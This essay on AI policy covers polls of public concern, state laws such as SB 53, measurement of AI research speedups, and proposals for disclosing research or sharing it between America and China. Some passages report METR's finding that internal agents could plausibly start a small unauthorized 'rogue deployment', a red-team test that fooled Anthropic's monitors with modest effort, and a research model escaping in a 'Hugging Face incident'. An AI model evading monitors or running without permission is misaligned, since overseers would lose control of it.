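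Anthropic's framework includes an early-warning threshold for research acceleration. Without that threshold, the company would have had less reason to estimate its speedup or to let METR check the estimate, so the alarm of 2023 probably contributed to the disclosures of 2026. But a company can rewrite its own framework when a rival catches up.

California turned some of these voluntary practices into law on its second attempt. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 signed a milder bill, SB 53. The largest developers must now publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments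 they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including for AI research.

SB 53 doesn't require anyone to develop AI more slowly. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company these duties cover. Public concern gave legislators a reason to keep trying after the veto, but experts and companies shaped what they passed. Anthropic says it helped pass SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. The public had asked for caution but got more disclosure, which would lead to caution only if people acted on what companies disclosed.

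### Explanations for the weak result

One explanation is that visible progress alarms people only while it is new. The 2024 Gallup and YouGov results support this, since people had grown used to chatbots by then and nothing terrible had happened. If so, supporters of restraint have perhaps a year after each shock to pass a durable measure. Biden's order came within that time but was not durable. California enacted SB 53, which was more durable, when worry about extinction was still below its 2023 level, so a durable law can pass without a peak in public fear.

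Warnings from experts may also have mattered more than the products. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded to the extinction statement by saying publicly that the government was looking at the problem very carefully, and five months later he hosted the Bletchley summit. The statement probably had less effect on the American public. The share of Americans who feared that AI would end the human race was 46% in April, before the statement came out, and 43% when YouGov (2023) asked again in November. The pause letter could have raised the April figure, but there is no earlier poll to compare it with.

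In Britain, 17% of people told YouGov that AI first made them think of an apocalypse, while 52% thought first of everyday effects such as jobs. Experts' warnings may therefore have influenced officials, while the public reacted mainly to the technology itself. The warnings and the news about the technology both came between Pew's two surveys, so the surveys can't show which caused the 14-point rise.

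In January, Amodei (2026) blamed the way some people had raised the alarm. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that at the peak of concern in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", using language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without enough evidence. He thought this made a backlash inevitable. By 2025, he argued, politicians were thinking about AI's opportunities rather than its risks, although the real danger was much closer than in 2023.

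The polls partly support him. In April 2023, Democrats and Republicans were about equally afraid that AI would end the human race. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that by September 2026, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. The questions were different, but the contrast fits his claim that the issue would become polarised. But a public backlash should have reduced concern, and Pew found almost no reduction. If there was a backlash, it was mostly among politicians and the technology industry, whose leaders had financial reasons to oppose regulation regardless of the critics' tone.

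Another doubt is whether slowing down in 2023 would have been worth it. Amodei thinks the models of that year were too weak to teach researchers much, and in his September essay he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If he is right, the public pressed for caution about three years too early, and developers lost little by ignoring the pressure.

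This argument is good for alignment research but weaker for government. Amodei himself wrote in June 2026 that Congress can take several years to act and that the early measures were at least a year behind the technology. Legislators and auditors could have used an extra year even if alignment researchers could not. Amodei also had an interest in the answer, because the company he ran would have had to stop training its next model.

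### Opinion and policy in 2026

Americans became more negative about AI again in the year before the developers' research figures drew attention. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in May 2026. Among adults under 30, it reached 47%. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier.

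Jobs are a likely reason. In Quinnipiac University's polls (2026), the share of respondents who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, a bigger change than on the question about daily life. In Pew's surveys, the share with a similar expectation rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that recruited people at random. All five found more negative than positive views of AI, though the size of the gap depended on the wording. When pollsters offered a neutral answer, many people chose it. Roser left out panels that anyone can join because they can produce absurd results. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked people it had recruited at random.

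Wording matters even more for questions about policy. In the June survey by AIPI, an advocacy group, only 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI (*AI Safety Majority Report*, 2026). But when YouGov (2026) asked in the spring, 31% supported the federal government blocking state laws. AIPI offered a compromise in which states could act until Congress did, while YouGov asked people to support or oppose a single proposal, and 30% of its respondents weren't sure.

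Pollsters with different sympathies have found support for slower AI development. In December 2025, eight in ten voters told Fox News that they preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September 2026 that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted companies to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

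The federal government has moved only partway toward caution. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage. In the poll it covered, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. The accord that Trump and six companies signed in September is voluntary. Illinois has gone further than California by requiring independent audits from 2028. In June, Anthropic proposed a federal law that would require outsiders to test powerful models for several dangers, including the ability to automate AI research, and would let the government block a model's release.

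### Whether people respond to a speedup they cannot see

In 2023 people could try ChatGPT and judge it for themselves, but they depend on companies, evaluators and the press to learn about a research speedup. Public opinion in September 2026 gives a rough idea of how they react to such news, because OpenAI published its figures on 6 September.

Most of the change in opinion had come earlier. Quinnipiac repeated its question about daily life that month and found that 53% expected more harm than good, which was well within the margin of error of its March result. The share who thought AI was developing too fast was 64% in late September. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put it at 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) at 71% in May. The pollsters offered respondents different answer options, so these figures can't show a small change,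 but there is no sign of a jump like the one in 2023.

Quinnipiac also found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, compared with 45% in YouGov's April poll. This gap isn't evidence of a sudden rise, because the polls worked differently. Quinnipiac asked whether future AI could "potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to agree with than YouGov's question about the end of the human race. YouGov also let people answer that they weren't sure.

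YouGov described concern as rising quickly in its poll of 18 to 21 September. By then people had also heard about the Hugging Face incident and read that the head of a leading AI company wanted to slow down. Quinnipiac introduced its results by mentioning warnings about rogue agents, not research speed. Even a clear rise in concern in September would therefore be poor evidence that the acceleration figures had an effect. All five surveys that Roser compared took place before METR's assessment of Anthropic came out in November.

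People may not see why the speed of research matters. In a survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025), the group behind the pause letter, found that few Americans expected expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI. Someone who doesn't expect this may hear that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast and think only that the company has become more efficient. The same survey found that just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Many people therefore want caution without having recursive self-improvement in mind.

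Once people understand a speedup in AI research, it could still worry them more than a product does, because it gives them nothing useful. YouGov (2025) found that in June 2025, 51% of people who used AI every week expected it to be good for society and 27% expected it to be bad. Among all Americans, 47% expected it to be bad. People who already like AI probably use it more, so this doesn't prove that using a chatbot makes anyone more favourable. But a company that releases a product can at least win over some of the people it alarms.

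The public's reaction also depends on who reports the speedup. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many would probably dismiss OpenAI's own estimate of the speedup as advertising, so an outside assessment like METR's is more likely to persuade them. Pollsters could test this by showing a random half of respondents an estimate, attributed to either the company or the evaluator, and then asking all respondents how fast AI should develop.

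So far, people have directed much of their anger at data centres, the physically visible part of the AI industry. Data centres became an issue in major races in the 2026 midterm elections. In AIPI's survey, 57% of voters supported banning new ones in their area, but only 38% did when they could choose safety standards for AI instead. Amodei saw the hostility to data centres as mostly an outlet for wider economic fears. A local ban would slow the growth of computing power even if its supporters knew nothing about automated research, although a company could build elsewhere.

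## Disclosing some facts to some audiences

A developer could tell the public how fast its research is going, report its security failures only to the government, and keep its training methods secret. Investors and ministries might still react to the speed, but rivals would have nothing to copy. Other proposals would give rivals far more, including the models a company uses for its own research. Each approach gives up some benefits of openness to keep others.

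### Measurements without methods

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measurements of how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still oversee it, and rates how sensitive each would be to disclose. Benchmark scores and staff surveys are among the least sensitive. One of the most sensitive is how a company divides its computing power among tasks, which would show competitors its resources and productivity but not how to build its models.

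A single measurement is easy to misread. One of the 14 is computing's share of all research spending, which should rise as agents replace people. If a company spends $3 billion on research computing and $1 billion on staff and all other research expenses, that share is 75%. If the price of the same computing rose by a third, the share would rise to 80% without any change in automation. Chan and colleagues therefore recommended using several measurements together.

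They also wanted companies to compare how much AI helps safety teams with how much it helps everyone else. This would be especially useful for pacing, because the safe speed of development depends on the speed of safety research. If agents doubled the speed of capability research but made safety research only 20% faster, a single company-wide figure would not show the gap.

Most of the measurements would arrive late, since they record automation that has already happened. They could also miss the most important step. If a company had automated nearly everything but still relied on people to choose the direction of its research, automating that last task could speed up progress enormously while barely changing the measurements.

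Chan and colleagues suggested that governments collect the more sensitive measurements in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals hide each company's figures less well when there are only a few companies. Suppose three developers spend an average of 20% of their computing power on running research agents. One that spends 30% can work out that the other two average 15%. With only two developers, each could calculate the other's exact figure. The public could not tell which company was moving fastest, and nobody could use the average to find out which had broken an agreement.

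### Reports to governments

Toner and colleagues described a two-tier system in which companies would give the government detailed, sensitive information and the public a more general account. Some participants in their workshop who had worked in government praised how willingly companies already shared information with agencies informally. Toner and colleagues cautioned that a strict legal duty to share might make companies more guarded, for example by giving their lawyers more say over what to disclose. The law could also keep requiring measurements that were no longer useful.

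IFP generally preferred public disclosure, except of breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about. It argued that most frontier developers in America and China probably already understand the general technical trends, so publishing them would hardly change who is ahead. But it opposed a legal duty to publish measurements of automation. It wanted Congress to protect whistleblowers and to require disclosure only about risk management, serious incidents and the principles that companies train their models to follow.

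When publication is voluntary, a company can free-ride by reading its rivals' figures and publishing none of its own. Companies that do publish give their rivals useful information and expose themselves to criticism. They may also publish their strong results and leave out the weak ones, as Chan and colleagues warned. A law that applied to every American developer would solve much of this in the United States, but it would not bind Chinese developers.

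Several bills before Congress would cover models that companies use only internally. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to periodically send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require a report when an internal model showed, without prompting, that it could materially accelerate AI research. According to IFP, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident.

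Reports of incidents could arrive much faster than reports of research speed. If companies reported their speed every quarter and took six weeks to prepare the figures, a breach of an agreed slowdown on the first day of a quarter would stay hidden for about four and a half months. The figures would arrive soon enough to help a legislator write a law, but perhaps too late to deter a rival from cheating.

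Confidential reports are less likely than public ones to attract investors, but voters can't react to them. Officials who worry mainly about China might use the reports to argue for going faster. The government would also need people who could tell whether a report was accurate. IFP recommended a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing body, and wanted it to place staff inside the companies.

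### Why self-reported speedups need checking

People can be badly wrong about how much AI speeds up their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR with 16 programmers who maintained large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. The programmers expected beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI.

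Outside experts did no better, with economists predicting a 39% reduction in time and machine learning specialists predicting 38%. The trial tested early-2025 tools on projects the programmers had known for an average of five years, so it doesn't show how much AI helps researchers now. But it is good evidence that honest, experienced people can get even the direction of the effect wrong.

When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR (2026) reported that tasks took ten of the original programmers an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought AI probably sped programmers up by then, but it considered the new estimates unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had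 held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

Holding back a few tasks can hide most of a speedup. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each without AI and 1.8 hours with it, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total time by 52%, from 38 hours to 18.2. If the programmer leaves out the long task, the measured saving is only 10%.

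Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's impressions. In early 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could examine the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It advised AI companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work.

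Companies also have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate their speedups, and a rival or regulator can't correct for this bias without knowing which motive is stronger.

Outside measurement helps but is imprecise. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was a doubling, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted could be interpreted in several ways. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

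Even a redacted assessment can change people's expectations about AI timelines. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's assessment led many people to expect powerful AI sooner.

### What outside assessors can learn

An assessor can publish conclusions about several companies without revealing how any of them builds its models. METR did this in its first Frontier Risk Report (May 2026), for which it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company.

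A METR researcher also tested Anthropic's monitoring by acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher worked inside the company for several weeks and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Regulators can act on a finding like this, and it doesn't help competitors build a better model. The main conclusions also cover the four companies as a group, so they reveal little about who is ahead.

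The process had drawbacks that readers of the report could not see. A METR researcher who ran it explained in Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, that every question METR put to the companies had to have an obvious connection to the risk of misaligned AI. METR couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail, so it had little chance of discovering problems it hadn't already thought of. Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a few people at METR could see all the information, and when they could finally discuss it with others, they found considerations they had missed.

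A friend of the researcher compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints. Embedded evaluators can inspect a company directly, which removes part of the problem, but companies still decide whether to admit them. xAI and the Chinese developers were not among the four companies in METR's report, so they could read about their competitors without giving evaluators similar access.

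### Publishing almost all research

The AI Futures Project went much further in AI 2040, its plan for an agreement between America and China to jointly regulate frontier AI. Its preferred design, total research transparency, would let the public see nearly all algorithms, code and experiments immediately. Models' weights and some of the training data would stay secret. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments on unfinished models, just as the companies' own researchers do.

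To protect the weights, the plan would limit the data leaving a research data centre to about one megabyte per second and publish a copy of everything that left. Even a thief who could use the whole connection would need almost 12 days to send one terabyte of weights. The limit would therefore work mainly by giving people time to notice the theft.

The plan also considers two less open designs. Under filtered transparency, researchers would work inside a secure site with American and Chinese auditors. They could go home, but only reports that both governments had approved could leave the site. Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors would stay on the site and could not communicate with anyone outside. In all three designs, the weights would also go to separate data centres that serve customers.

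The authors made very rough guesses about how much algorithmic progress would leak from each design, and noted that they were not security experts. The last column of the table is an illustration that assumes official projects make their algorithms ten times as efficient, and that a covert project's efficiency rises by a factor of 10 raised to the power of the share that leaks.

| Design | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks | Efficiency gain for a covert project |
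|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | about 67% | 4.7× |
| Filtered transparency | about 47% | 3.0× |
| Algorithmic security | about 14% | 1.4× |

Filtering reports would deny a covert project only about a third of its gain, because researchers can remember good ideas and take them home. Even with total transparency, a covert project with a fiftieth as many chips as the official projects would have only about a hundredth of their effective computing power. The danger from leaks depends heavily on whether governments can find large hidden data centres. If they can't, a fourth option, banning large-scale AI research, may be safer because there would be no new algorithms to leak.

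The paper's most interesting claim is that sharing every algorithm would remove the reason to race for one. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in ordinary language so that people can monitor it. But each company has a reason to develop reasoning that people can't read, because it might make models better and a rival might develop it first. If all research were public, a company could see that nobody else was trying, and it would gain little by trying first because everyone would get the result at once. Gan's model, in which immediate publication slows every company down, supports this argument.

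Sharing would weaken the incentive but not remove it. Suppose a new algorithm costs $400 million to find and would win $1 billion of business from rivals if it stayed secret. If it became public immediately, it would win no business, and the company would look for it only if it expected to save more than $400 million on its own computing. The largest developers might still find the search worthwhile. They could also compete for better training data, since some of it would remain secret. Companies might spend less on expensive safety methods if rivals could copy those too, unless regulators required the spending.

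Total transparency would make cheating much harder, because a company could not predict what thousands of outsiders would look for in its records. It would also let far more people check safety claims. But companies might avoid research that could embarrass them if they could not hide the results. Published algorithms could also help people with harmful aims by reducing the number of chips they needed to train their own model.

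Politics is probably the biggest obstacle. The METR researcher who admired the idea pointed out that it would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and require America to give up much of its lead over China. The researcher expected a more limited system, built on outside auditing. AI 2040 accepts that its preferred design would help covert projects, but gives more weight to the risk that governments would regulate badly without public scrutiny. Someone who fears a secret Chinese or American project more than bad regulation should prefer one of the closed designs.

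### Sharing internal models with rivals

A less sweeping proposal, called internal model transparency, would require a company that starts using a new model internally to give researchers at rival companies access to it. Companies could still keep their algorithms secret. The aim is to reduce the competitive advantage companies gain from automated research.

Suppose Anthropic has the best model for coding and Google DeepMind has the best one for science. Anthropic can use its coding model to build a better science model and overtake DeepMind. If DeepMind could use the same coding model, it could combine it with its own scientific data and stay ahead. Anthropic would then have less reason to pay for research automation, because it would also help its competitor. Free-riding is usually a problem for schemes that rely on sharing, but here it is supposed to slow the companies down.

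The proposal's author conceded that it would probably speed up the field at first, because companies that had fallen behind could rejoin the race. If AI doubles research speed at the leading company and raises it by 30% at two others, their average speed is about 1.5 times what it was. Giving all three the leader's model could raise the average to twice the original speed. Any slowdown would come later, when companies invested less in the next generation of research agents. They would still have a strong reason to build good coding models, because customers pay for them.

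Sharing would also narrow the gap between the companies. In the race models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, close rivals are the most tempted to cut safety when a small lead decides the winner. Internal model transparency would therefore be safest if it also made leads matter less, by preventing a company from using its best model to pull further ahead. A company with more chips could still extend its lead.

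Compliance looks easy to check, since an inspector would only have to compare the model a company's staff use with the one its rivals receive. But the company could still charge rivals an absurd price or limit their use of it. Rivals might also train their own models on its outputs. New internal models may be dangerous too. The model behind the Hugging Face incident was for research only, and giving more people access to it could have increased the risk of misuse, though safety teams elsewhere might have found its faults before it escaped.

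A law that covered only American companies would let Chinese developers continue automating their research without sharing anything. According to the proposal, China would probably agree to join, because sharing helps whoever is behind. Washington might refuse for the same reason. American officials have accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale, and the proposal would give those companies better models to copy.

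### A joint laboratory

America and China could also build their most capable models together in a single laboratory. Each government would see progress as it happened, sooner than any system of reports would allow, and neither could pull ahead through work done there.

The race could continue outside the laboratory, though. Each country could send its second-best researchers, keep its most promising ideas at home and run a covert project using what it learned at the laboratory. Preventing this would require the same monitoring of chips and data centres as an agreement between separate projects. The host country might also seize the model weights in a crisis. And if the laboratory replaced all competing developers, no rival would be left to point out its mistakes.

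IFP recommended smaller steps that would be useful with or without a joint laboratory. It wanted Washington to use its dialogue with China to draft common guidelines for very rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying them. It also proposed building a data centre where outsiders could verify what the chips were doing. Neither step would require the two countries to share their methods.

### How the designs compare

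The table gives the likely effects of each design if governments and companies carried it out more or less as intended.

| Design | What rivals or covert projects could copy | Effect on racing | Detecting a broken agreement | Public pressure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published measurements | Almost nothing | Could attract money and alarm rivals | Poor, because figures are late and easy to distort | Strong if people believe the figures | Silent companies free-ride on candid ones |
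| Confidential reports to government | Little, unless reports leak | Little effect on investors, but could alarm officials | Fair at home, poor abroad | Weak | Foreign developers don't report |
| Outside assessment with redactions | Little | Credible speed figures could still spur rivals | Good if assessors stay inside and report quickly | Strong | Companies can refuse or limit access |
| Internal model transparency | Use of the model, and its outputs for training | Faster at first, perhaps slower later | Fair, because rivals see each new model | Weak unless outside evaluators also get access | Misuse, and high prices or limits that keep rivals out |
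| Total research transparency | About 67% of algorithmic progress | Much less reason to race for algorithms | Very good at official sites | Strong | Covert projects, and opposition from leading companies |
| Filtered transparency | About 47% of algorithmic progress | Companies still gain from secret algorithms | Good at official sites | Depends on the redactions | Covert projects, and too few auditors |
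| Algorithmic security | About 14% of algorithmic progress | Companies still gain from secret algorithms | Good for auditors on the site | Very weak | Everyone outside has to trust the auditors |
| Joint US-China laboratory | Whatever researchers take home | No race inside, but possibly one outside | Very good inside, poor outside | Depends on what it publishes | Covert national projects |
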